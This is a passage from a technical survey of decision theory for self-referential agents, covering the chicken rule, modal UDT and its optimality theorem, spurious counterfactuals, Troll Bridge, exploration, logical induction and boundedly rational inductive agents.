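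The rule also blocks the argument from Löb's theorem, which needs S to prove "if it is provable that X outputs a, then X outputs a". Under the rule, a proof that X outputs a would make X output b, unless S also proved that X doesn't output a.

S can't carry out the three-line argument because it can't prove its own soundness. This is fortunate, because if S could prove that the payoffs are unique, it could also prove that X outputs b, which would trigger step 1.

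Newcomb's problem works the same way if the prediction is another run of X, and so does the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Like NDT, and unlike the substitution method, X doesn't need anyone to mark the calls to its code.

X gives up in step 2 if some action has no provable payoff. A commenter suggested counting missing payoffs as 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but didn't want to call the resulting choice optimal, because such gaps often arise in games between players with different payoffs, for which he had no good solution.

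Another commenter saw a more general benefit. Since S doesn't rule out any action, one can add "X outputs x" to S for any x without contradiction, so each action has a consistent theory of its consequences. The commenter later found this less interesting. One could get the same effect by replacing X in the game with an equivalent program that S can't analyse, but anyone who can find every instance of X has already solved the harder problem.

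### Modal UDT

Slepnev also formulated a proof-based agent in provability logic, a language that has the symbol □ for "PA proves" but leaves out the rest of arithmetic. The agent and the game are formulas that can refer to each other, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair has exactly one solution. This makes it much easier to prove general results about how agents behave.

The agent, modal UDT, uses Soares and Fallenstein's search, which tries the best outcome first. For each outcome, the agent checks the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one that PA proves leads to that outcome.

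Modal UDT has no separate chicken step, but its search order has a similar effect. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action. PA then proves that this action leads to the best outcome, because any conditional that assumes the action is taken is provable. The agent's search therefore ends at the best outcome. The agent takes an action that PA proves leads there, and since PA is sound, it gets that outcome.

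Modal UDT either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. For example, if it checks the $10 before the $5, PA can prove that it takes the $10. PA can then also prove "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $10", which is spurious but harmless.

### The optimality theorem

Modal UDT is optimal on provably extensional problems if its formal system is strong enough. A problem is provably extensional if one can prove that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This is a formal version of LaVictoire's idea of a fair problem. For every such problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT does as well as any agent can if it searches for proofs in PA plus φ.

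The proof takes φ to be a list of what each constant program gets:

1. PA plus φ proves what a program that always takes action x gets. Because the problem is provably extensional, it also proves that modal UDT would get the same outcome if it took x.
2. Let x be an action that leads to the best attainable outcome. The search ends at the latest when it reaches that outcome and x.
3. If the search ends earlier, the agent takes some other action, and gets the outcome it proved because PA plus φ is sound. This outcome is at least as good, and no agent can get a better one.

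On its own, this improves little on a given payoff matrix, because φ supplies the payoffs. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* weakens the assumption. Modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory if modal UDT's formal system proves what the rival does and what payoff it gets.

According to the discussion of that result, nobody has to supply facts about the particular problem. Fallenstein and Herreshoff found that a strong enough consistency axiom suffices, so the agent can search in PA+n for a large enough n. Fallenstein also checked that the theorem should hold for a version with an explicit chicken step.

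No single n is enough for every problem, though. Suppose a game computes what modal UDT with PA+5 would do in it and rewards only players that do something else. The reward depends only on the player's action, so the game is provably extensional. Modal UDT with PA+5 loses, although some constant program wins. With a large enough n, modal UDT can prove what the weaker version does and take a different action, but a similar game would defeat that stronger version, so no agent is best on every fair problem.

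The theorem also doesn't cover games that pay according to what PA can prove about the agent. Consider two games with actions a and b. The first pays 1 if PA proves that the agent outputs a, and the second pays 1 if PA proves that it outputs b. Otherwise they pay 0. A constant program can win either game, but no decision theory of this modal kind wins both:

1. Such a theory's output depends on the game only through claims about what is provable. If PA were inconsistent, all these claims would be true, so the theory would give the same output in both games. PA can prove this.
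2. Suppose the theory wins both games. PA then proves that it outputs a in the first and b in the second.
3. PA therefore proves that the outputs differ, which by line 1 means that it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA would then be inconsistent.

### A wrong payoff without a conflicting proof

The chicken rule prevents an action from having conflicting provable payoffs, but its only provable payoff can still be wrong. In a variant of the five-and-ten problem, action 2 always yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it.

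| | PA doesn't rule out action 1 | PA rules out action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X outputs 1 | 10 | 0 |
| X outputs 2 | 5 | 5 |

If X outputs 1, PA can't have proved otherwise, because PA is sound. So a program that always outputs 1 gets 10, but modal UDT outputs 2 and gets 5. To see why, let C be the statement "if X outputs 1, then PA proves that X doesn't output 1".

1. Suppose PA proves C. It then also proves "if X outputs 1, then U = 0", because that is what the game pays when PA rules out action 1.
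2. Suppose also that X outputs 1. PA proves that action 2 pays 5, so X's search must have ended by the time it considered action 2 and a payoff of 5. X must therefore have found a proof that action 1 pays 10 or 5.
3. PA has now proved two different payoffs for action 1, so it proves that X doesn't output 1.
4. So if C is provable, C is true. PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves C.
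5. PA therefore proves that action 1 pays 0. If X output 1, PA would, by C, have proved a falsehood. So X outputs 2.

PA doesn't prove that X avoids action 1, because if it did, it would also prove that action 1 yields 10, and X would output 1. So PA rules out neither action and proves exactly one payoff for each, as the chicken rule is meant to ensure, but the payoff it proves for action 1 is 0.

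The problem comes from how the rule keeps action 1 possible. PA's axioms allow nonstandard numbers. In every number system that satisfies the axioms and where X outputs 1, some nonstandard number encodes a "proof" that X doesn't output 1. This "proof" leads X to take action 1. When X considers action 1, it is in effect considering a world where its formal system has proved a falsehood, and this game, unlike most, has a different payoff in that world.

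This game isn't fair in LaVictoire's sense, so it doesn't contradict the optimality theorem. It is still more worrying than a game that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. In that game, modal UDT can't prove a payoff for either action, which at least shows that PA is too weak for the problem. In this one, it proves a payoff for each action, with no sign that one of the payoffs is wrong. The proof applies to an agent that uses PA, but one can write a similar game for an agent with a stronger system.

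### Short proofs

The same game is a counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture that a much shorter proof indicates the genuine counterfactual. PA proves that action 1 yields 0 and has no proof that it yields 10. The conjecture, nicknamed the "Trolljecture" by participants, came out of a MIRI workshop on decision theory, where most of them thought it must be false until they failed to find a counterexample.

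The counterexample described earlier, in which action 1 yields 10 only if PA is consistent, also has a version without a limit on proof length. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* explains why PA can't prove that action 1 yields 10 in this version. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed, so it would take action 1 and get 0. PA can't rule out this case because it can't prove its own consistency.

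One defense of the payoff of 0 is that, as far as can be proved in PA, the agent would make PA inconsistent by taking action 1. A commenter suggested this but mostly didn't believe it. The agent's choice seems unlikely to make arithmetic inconsistent.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the conjecture with a different measure based on proof length, but a later note on the post reports that this version fails too. *Counterfactual Induction* builds counterfactuals based on proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. This gives definite answers about impossible worlds, though a definite answer may still be wrong, as the payoff of 0 shows. The approach also required a more general notion than a probability distribution.

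### When the agent can simulate its predictor

In Newcomb's problem, an agent may do worse if it can work out the prediction. Once the agent knows what the predictor P has done, taking both boxes always pays 1 more. P can foresee this and leave the opaque box empty. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses this difficulty, which it credits to Gary Drescher, and gives two formal cases.

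Both cases use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. One program has stronger axioms and searches for ZFC proofs up to a maximum length, N, while the other has more computing power and searches all proofs in PA. X looks for the best payoff first, and P fills the opaque box only if it proves that X takes one box.

| | P searches | X searches | X's output | Payoff |
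|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | all proofs in PA | ZFC, up to length N | one box | 100 |
| Agent simulates predictor | ZFC, up to length N | all proofs in PA | both boxes | 1 |

In the first case, X always halts, so PA can prove what it outputs. ZFC has a short proof of this, and it also proves that PA is sound. X can therefore prove that P predicts correctly, and so that taking one box pays 100. It finds no proof that either action pays 101, or that taking both boxes pays 100, so it takes one box.

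In the second case, P always halts, and PA can prove what P does:

1. If P fills the box, PA proves this. X then proves that taking both boxes pays 101, and takes both.
2. If P leaves the box empty, PA proves this. The best payoff X can prove is 1 for taking both boxes, so it takes both.
3. ZFC has short proofs of lines 1 and 2. P therefore proves that X takes both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.

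P's prediction is correct, but PA can't prove that P is reliable because it can't prove that ZFC is sound. If PA could prove both what P predicts and that the prediction is correct, it would also prove what X does, and X would do something else because of its search order. In this game, PA proves what P predicts but not that the prediction is correct, so X treats the contents of the box as fixed.

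A commenter thought that X might be right to take both boxes, since it has no proof that P's system is consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that X proves "if X takes one box, then U = 0" but not "if X takes one box, then U = 100". A programmer who knows that P is reliable would prefer to submit a one-boxer.

The failure doesn't depend on comparing a limited search with an unlimited one. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gets the same two results when both programs have oracles. The program that uses ZFC has a halting oracle, and the other has a stronger oracle but weaker axioms.

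Extra computing power can also be a disadvantage in Slepnev's number-writing game. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* discusses a version in which the agent can simulate its human opponent, and the human can exploit the agent by writing 9, as the program described earlier did.

### Objections to the rule

The rule looks perverse, but it never triggers if S is sound. Suppose the one-player game has a third option, c, that costs X $1,000,000. Anyone who reads the code can see that X won't choose c, but if S proved it, X would choose c immediately. The only drawback is that X can't prove this obvious fact about itself, which could matter if it has to plan around its own later choices.

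Benson-Tilsen objects that such an agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He is also unsure whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. But his analysis of search orders provides slight evidence that agents may need something like the rule if they know every consequence of their axioms. He therefore favours studying agents that are uncertain about mathematics.

The chicken rule is hard to extend to agents that assign probabilities to logical statements. The obvious equivalent is for the agent to immediately take any action to which it assigns probability zero. But Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for such probabilities, this may only make the action's probability infinitesimal instead of zero.

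The rule can also do real harm if S is unsound. An inconsistent system proves that X avoids every action, so X takes whichever one it checks first, even if that is c. Consistency alone isn't enough to prevent harm. Suppose S is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent:

1. S proves that it is itself inconsistent, and therefore that it proves everything, including that X avoids the first action on its list.
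2. So S proves that step 1 makes X take the first action, and therefore that X avoids the second.
3. But S is in fact consistent, so it doesn't prove that X avoids the first action. X moves on to the second, finds that S rules it out, and takes it.

If c is second on the list, X loses $1,000,000. Hardly anyone doubts that PA is sound, but an agent in the real world also needs axioms about its surroundings, and some of those may be false. Someone who could add the axiom "X doesn't output c" could make X output c. X is then vulnerable to whoever supplies its information, like the agent with a given matrix.

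*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that spurious counterfactuals can return through facts that only correlate with the choice. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose and no other. Brain scans might let us prove that it pictures 5 without first proving that it chooses 5. If we then assume that it chooses 10, it must picture both numbers, which is a contradiction, so we can derive any payoff for choosing 10.

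This objection fails against an agent with an oracle. If S proves that the agent pictures 5, and that it would picture only 10 if it chose 10, then S also proves that it doesn't choose 10. The oracle reports this even if nobody has written down the proof, so the agent chooses 10. A sound S therefore can't prove both statements.

The post's more persuasive argument is that the rule is a hack that avoids one contradiction without defining how to construct counterfactuals. The variant of the five-and-ten problem supports this because X gets the wrong payoff there without any contradiction.

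### Versions with limited proofs

No program can implement the oracle. Limiting the proof search doesn't by itself prevent self-fulfilling proofs, because Löb's theorem has bounded versions, such as the one in Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

The designer must also choose how large to make a fixed limit. Slepnev calls the limit in his earlier agent a "magic constant", because one can't derive it from the game code alone. Making it larger may not help, since the limit is part of the agent's code and changing it can lengthen the proofs about the agent.

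*A model of UDT without proof limits* lets the agent set the limit for the chicken rule during its search. The agent first looks for a provable payoff for each action, with no limit on proof length. Once it has one for every action, it takes the length L of the longest proof it found and applies the chicken rule to proofs shorter than a much larger number, such as 10^L.

Suppose action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10, but X has found a spurious proof that action 2 pays 0. The longest proof found so far has 100 symbols, and a genuine proof that action 2 pays 10 would have 1,000. Together, the two proofs show that X doesn't take action 2. The combined proof has little more than 1,100 symbols, far below the limit of 10^100, so X finds it and, by the chicken rule, takes action 2. But a sound system can't prove that X avoids an action it takes, so X can't have found the spurious proof.

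The protection is weaker than with an oracle because it depends on the length of the genuine proof. If that proof has more than 10^100 symbols, the chicken step may not find the conflict. Slepnev's example with a long computation showed that a game can lengthen the genuine proof without lengthening the spurious one. X also never stops searching if some action has no provable payoff.

When X does halt, PA can still prove any payoff for the actions X didn't take. The limit only ensures that such proofs are too long for X to have found. Even that takes far too much computation, since with L = 100, X would have to check every text of up to 10^100 symbols before choosing between 5 and 10.

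## Learning payoffs by trying actions

An agent can also estimate an action's payoff from earlier rounds in which it took that action. This requires repeated rounds and memory, but no proof or given payoff matrix. Programs in LaVictoire's tournament can't learn this way because they keep no data between rounds.

### A low estimate that nothing corrects

Suppose X plays the one-player game 1,000 times, each time outputting the action with the higher estimated payoff. Its estimate for an action is the average payoff it has received for that action, or a starting estimate if it hasn't tried the action. Suppose the starting estimates are 1 for a and, perhaps because of a spurious proof, 0 for b. X outputs a and receives $1, which leaves its estimates unchanged, so it outputs a in every later round too. X earns $1,000 when it could have earned $10,000, and no payoff it receives contradicts its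 estimate for b.

An estimate that is too high gets corrected. If X had started with an estimate of 20 for b, it would have output b, received $10 and lowered its estimate to 10.

The usual remedy is again to act at random with a small probability ε, which is called epsilon-exploration. In the table, X tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b in these trial rounds. The first time it outputs b, its estimate for b rises to 10, and from then on it outputs b except when the coin picks a in a trial round.

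| ε | Average wait for the first b | Average payoff per round after that | Expected total over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never happens | none | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 rounds | $9.9955 | about $2,900 |
| 1% | 200 rounds | $9.955 | about $8,200 |
| 10% | 20 rounds | $9.55 | about $9,400 |

If X explores at a higher rate, it finds b sooner but loses more payoff afterwards. X can avoid most of this loss by exploring less over time. If it explores with probability 1/t in round t, it is certain to try b eventually, while the share of rounds it spends exploring shrinks towards zero.

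### When a trial differs from a choice

Demski and Garrabrant point out that exploration works only if the agent can't predict its own trials. Otherwise X could treat trial rounds as a separate case. It would learn that b pays $10 in a trial, but its estimate for b in ordinary rounds would stay at 0, because it never outputs b in them. They suggest making the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. This resembles the chicken rule, but it is triggered by high confidence instead of proof.

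Trials can also mislead if someone else can tell them apart from choices. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. An agent that steals only in rare random trials may get the job and keep what it takes, so its trials suggest that stealing is profitable, even though an agent with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job.

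In the discussion of their forum post *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant gives an example in which X and a predictor each choose heads or tails, and X wins if the choices match. The predictor knows the probability that X chooses heads, but not which side X will choose. It chooses heads if this probability is below 1/2, and tails otherwise.

Suppose X chooses heads 99% of the time. The predictor then always chooses tails, so X loses with heads and wins whenever it tries tails. If X concludes that tails is better and chooses it 99% of the time, the predictor switches to heads. X wins 1% of rounds either way, although it could win half of them by choosing each side with probability 1/2. X recorded every payoff correctly, but it only observed the payoff of tails while it was rarely choosing tails.

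Trying an action can also be fatal. Suppose the one-player game has a third option that shuts X down for good, and X explores 1% of the time, choosing equally among the three options. X's chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is (1 − 1/300)^1000, or about 3.5%.

Garrabrant considers an agent that rarely explores, but simulates worlds in which its random numbers came out differently and learns from the actions it tries there. This works only if the environment doesn't respond to what happens in the simulated worlds. He also thinks giving an agent random numbers that affect nothing except its action amounts to giving it a causal counterfactual. As with substitution, someone has to separate the agent from its environment first.

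### Probabilities for unproved statements

An agent that reasons about code can combine experience with logic. In 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues developed logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A logical inductor works like a market that sells shares in statements. Each share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Prices change from day to day. The defining criterion is, roughly, that no polynomial-time trading strategy makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

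This leads to sensible probabilities. Suppose the market kept selling shares in "this digit is 7" at 5 cents for a long series of remote digits of π. About one share in ten would pay $1, so a trader who bought one each time would gain 5 cents per share on average. No trader can keep profiting like this forever, so the price has to rise to about 10 cents, unless some fast calculation predicts the digits better.

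These probabilities give an agent a basis for choosing that NDT lacks. In the earlier game of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a program that consults a remote digit of π, the agent can choose Paper even though it can't prove a payoff for any throw.

But this guarantee applies only in the long run. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. A programmer therefore can't use the theory to work out when the prices will be good enough to act on.

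The prices also don't solve the problem of untaken actions. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant describes an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly and uses a logical inductor to estimate its utility given each action. It takes the $5 if that has the higher conditional expectation, and otherwise the $10. Garrabrant argues that the agent might not learn to take the $10. A trader can bet that the $10 brings a low payoff, using contracts that are void if the agent takes the $5. If these bets push the expectation for the $10 low enough, the agent takes the $5, the contracts are void, and the trader loses nothing.

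The forum post *passing troll bridge* identifies a flaw in this argument. If a proof appeared that the $10 pays well, another trader could buy any number of shares in that statement without risk, and so overwhelm the first trader. But the post also states a strong suspicion that choosing the order in which proofs appear could still make any logical inductor settle on either bill. Random trials help because the agent sometimes takes the $10, and the first trader then loses its bets.

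### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* argues that a spurious belief can persist even when an agent uses probabilities and tries actions. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, who devised the problem as a counterexample to counterfactuals based on proof length.

An agent can cross a bridge, which yields 10, or wade through a stream, which yields 0. If the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, and the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10. Apart from the payoffs, this is the earlier counterexample in which action 1 yields 10 only if PA is consistent. As before, the agent chooses the worse action. PA proves the statement C, "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and the agent wades through the stream, although a program that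 always crossed would get 10.

The post derives C by applying Löb's theorem while assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter rightly called this a possible gap, because the theorem requires PA to prove the premise without that assumption. The earlier argument from Gödel's second theorem avoids this gap.

Demski objects to this agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, but not to its choice, since the agent acts only on proofs and PA can't prove its own consistency. One would expect an agent that weighs probabilities to do better. If it gave the explosion a probability of r, crossing would be worth 10(1 − r) − 10r = 10 − 20r, so it should cross if r is less than 1/2.

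His second agent does use probabilities, assigning 1 to whatever is provable and 0 to whatever is refutable. If it assigns probability 0 to an action, it takes that action, which is a version of the chicken rule. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, or the stream if the expected payoffs are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing.

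1. Suppose C is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of C. If it gave crossing any positive probability, it would expect −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream, and so take the stream.
3. It must therefore have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0, so the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, C is provable, and the agent takes the stream.

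The agent would refuse to cross even if the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001, because it is certain of the loss and gives the gain of 10 no weight.

Random trials don't solve the problem, because Demski's troll can count a random trial as a dumb reason too. A similar argument then applies to an agent that explores. According to the post, an agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof one day and never choose to cross again. Demski doesn't give the details of this case.

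For a learner that does no logical reasoning, the outcome depends instead on its starting estimate of the payoff for crossing. If the estimate is 5, the learner crosses by choice, gets 10 and keeps crossing. If it is −1, the learner crosses only in trials, where the bridge always explodes, so it never finds out that crossing by choice is safe. Demski considers this less troubling, because nothing forces the learner to start with a low estimate.

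### Replies to Troll Bridge

Several commenters defended the agent or proposed ways around the argument. One thought its reasoning was sane because the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea. Such a proof would mean that it had proved its own consistency and was therefore inconsistent, so it had better not cross.

Demski answered with the example of a chess player who sees that sacrificing his queen leads to checkmate in four moves. The player thinks that only bad players put their queen in danger, concludes that he would play the remaining moves badly, and decides against the sacrifice. But whether the sacrifice is bad depends on those moves, so he shouldn't assume he will play them badly just because he sacrificed his queen. This comparison is more convincing for the second agent than for the first, because the first has no way to take a calculated risk.

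Another objection was that the argument depends on the agent's default action. If the first agent also crossed when it found no relevant proof, its crossing would no longer show that PA had proved a payoff of 10. Demski replied that the troll could then blow up the bridge whenever the agent crossed by default. This saves the argument but requires a troll designed for each agent.

A third commenter expected an agent with limited computing power to cross, because it might be fairly confident of its own consistency and might never have seen the proof of C. Demski accepted that the bounded case needs further assumptions, since a limited search may miss the proof, but he thought a bounded version of Löb's theorem could still make the argument work. Someone else suggested that the agent stop thinking before it reached the proof. But the proof is short and good estimates take time, so an agent that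 stopped early enough to miss the proof would act on poor estimates.

*passing troll bridge* proposes changing the market itself. In a standard logical inductor, traders can buy unlimited shares in a proved statement because they risk nothing. The agent therefore comes to believe any proof that crossing is bad, and the Löbian argument depends on this. The post limits how many shares each trader can buy. It also adds a well-funded trader that bets on a safe crossing and seems able to keep the agent crossing except in trials. The result assumes that reports of successful crossings and explosions arrive without bias, and one step remains unproved. The post calls its solution "horribly hacky", partly because it still uses exploration. The solution also requires a programmer who already knows that the agent should cross.

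Demski prefers to let an agent learn its counterfactuals from experience. The agent's expectation for an action would have to match the results when it takes that action, but wouldn't have to follow from what it can prove about other cases. An agent that had often crossed safely could then still expect a payoff of 10 from crossing. However, its expectations may conflict with a conditional it can prove.

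### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of learning that doesn't define payoffs for untaken actions. In each round, an agent chooses from a finite set of options and estimates its reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The hypotheses might, for example, be all programs that run within a certain time limit.

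A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) has to meet two conditions. First, it must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. If its estimate in round t is eₜ and its reward is rₜ, then for any ε > 0, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds must eventually stay below ε.

The second condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent may reject such a hypothesis infinitely often only if it has tested it and found that it breaks its promises. A test is a round in which the agent takes the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over its tests so far, of

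reward received − reward promised.

If the agent keeps rejecting the hypothesis, its record in the rounds of rejection must fall without limit.

We can apply this to the one-player game by dividing the payoffs by 10, so that a yields 0.1 and b yields 1. The hypothesis "take b, which yields 1" always predicts the payoff correctly, so its record never falls below 0. A BRIA can therefore reject it only finitely often, and after the last rejection the BRIA's estimate must always be 1. To avoid overestimating, the BRIA must then receive 1 on average, so the share of rounds in which it takes b approaches 1.

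Both conditions are necessary. Without the first, the agent could take a forever while estimating 1, and no hypothesis would predict a higher payoff. Without the second, it could take a forever and correctly estimate 0.1. A belief that b yields nothing can't stop the agent from trying b, because the agent must test hypotheses that predict a higher payoff than it expects, whatever other hypotheses predict.

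The paper's first theorem shows that a program can meet these conditions. If a program can list the hypotheses and each runs within a given time limit, some BRIA that covers them all needs only slightly more time than that limit. The proof constructs the agent as an auction:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate.
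3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance. In round t, for example, hypothesis number i might get 1/(t × i²).

Suppose the hypothesis "take b, which yields 1" wins for the first time with a bid of 0.2. It receives 1, so it has at least 1 afterwards and can bid its full promise in the next round. If "take a, which yields 1" wins with the same bid, it gets back only 0.1. It then has to save up its allowance before it can compete again, which takes longer each time because the allowance shrinks. But every hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, so an unlucky start can't exclude one permanently. The total allowance paid out in each round falls towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating in the long run.

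Another theorem gives a lower bound on a BRIA's average reward. Suppose that in every round t the agent can quickly identify an option that pays at least Lₜ if chosen. If the agent's hypotheses include all efficiently computable ones, its long-run average reward will be at least the average of Lₜ. A similar result holds for options with unpredictable payoffs. Suppose one option pays a remote binary digit of π and another pays a known amount x. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to choose the digit when x is less than 1/2.

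The theory also covers a game that seems to make optimal choice impossible. One option always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew both rewards would want whichever option it wasn't going to take. A BRIA learns to take the safe 1/2 in almost every round. Each time it does, the other option would have given 1, so it falls short by 1/2 under a standard that compares its reward with what the other option would have given. An agent could meet such a standard by choosing at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues reject this requirement because it can lower the reward the agent gets.

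A BRIA's tests don't have to be random either, so the predictor in Newcomb's problem may be able to foresee them. If it correctly foresees every choice, including tests, it fills the opaque box whenever the agent takes one box. Tests of the hypothesis that recommends one-boxing then yield the promised reward, and the agent learns to take one box. But if the predictor considers only the agent's usual behaviour and ignores tests, an agent that usually takes both boxes finds the opaque box empty whenever it tests one-boxing. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply in that case.

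When two BRIAs play each other, each earns at least the highest payoff that a single fixed action guarantees. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, the same minimum that an agent can guarantee when it is given the payoff matrix. The theorem shows that some pairs of BRIAs learn to cooperate and get 10 each, but other pairs may settle close to mutual defection.

All these guarantees concern the long run, so a BRIA may choose badly for any finite number of rounds. For the same reason, the theory can't determine what a BRIA should do in a single game. A BRIA also aims only at the reward of the current round. It would learn to take an option that pays 1 now even if this left it only worthless options afterwards.
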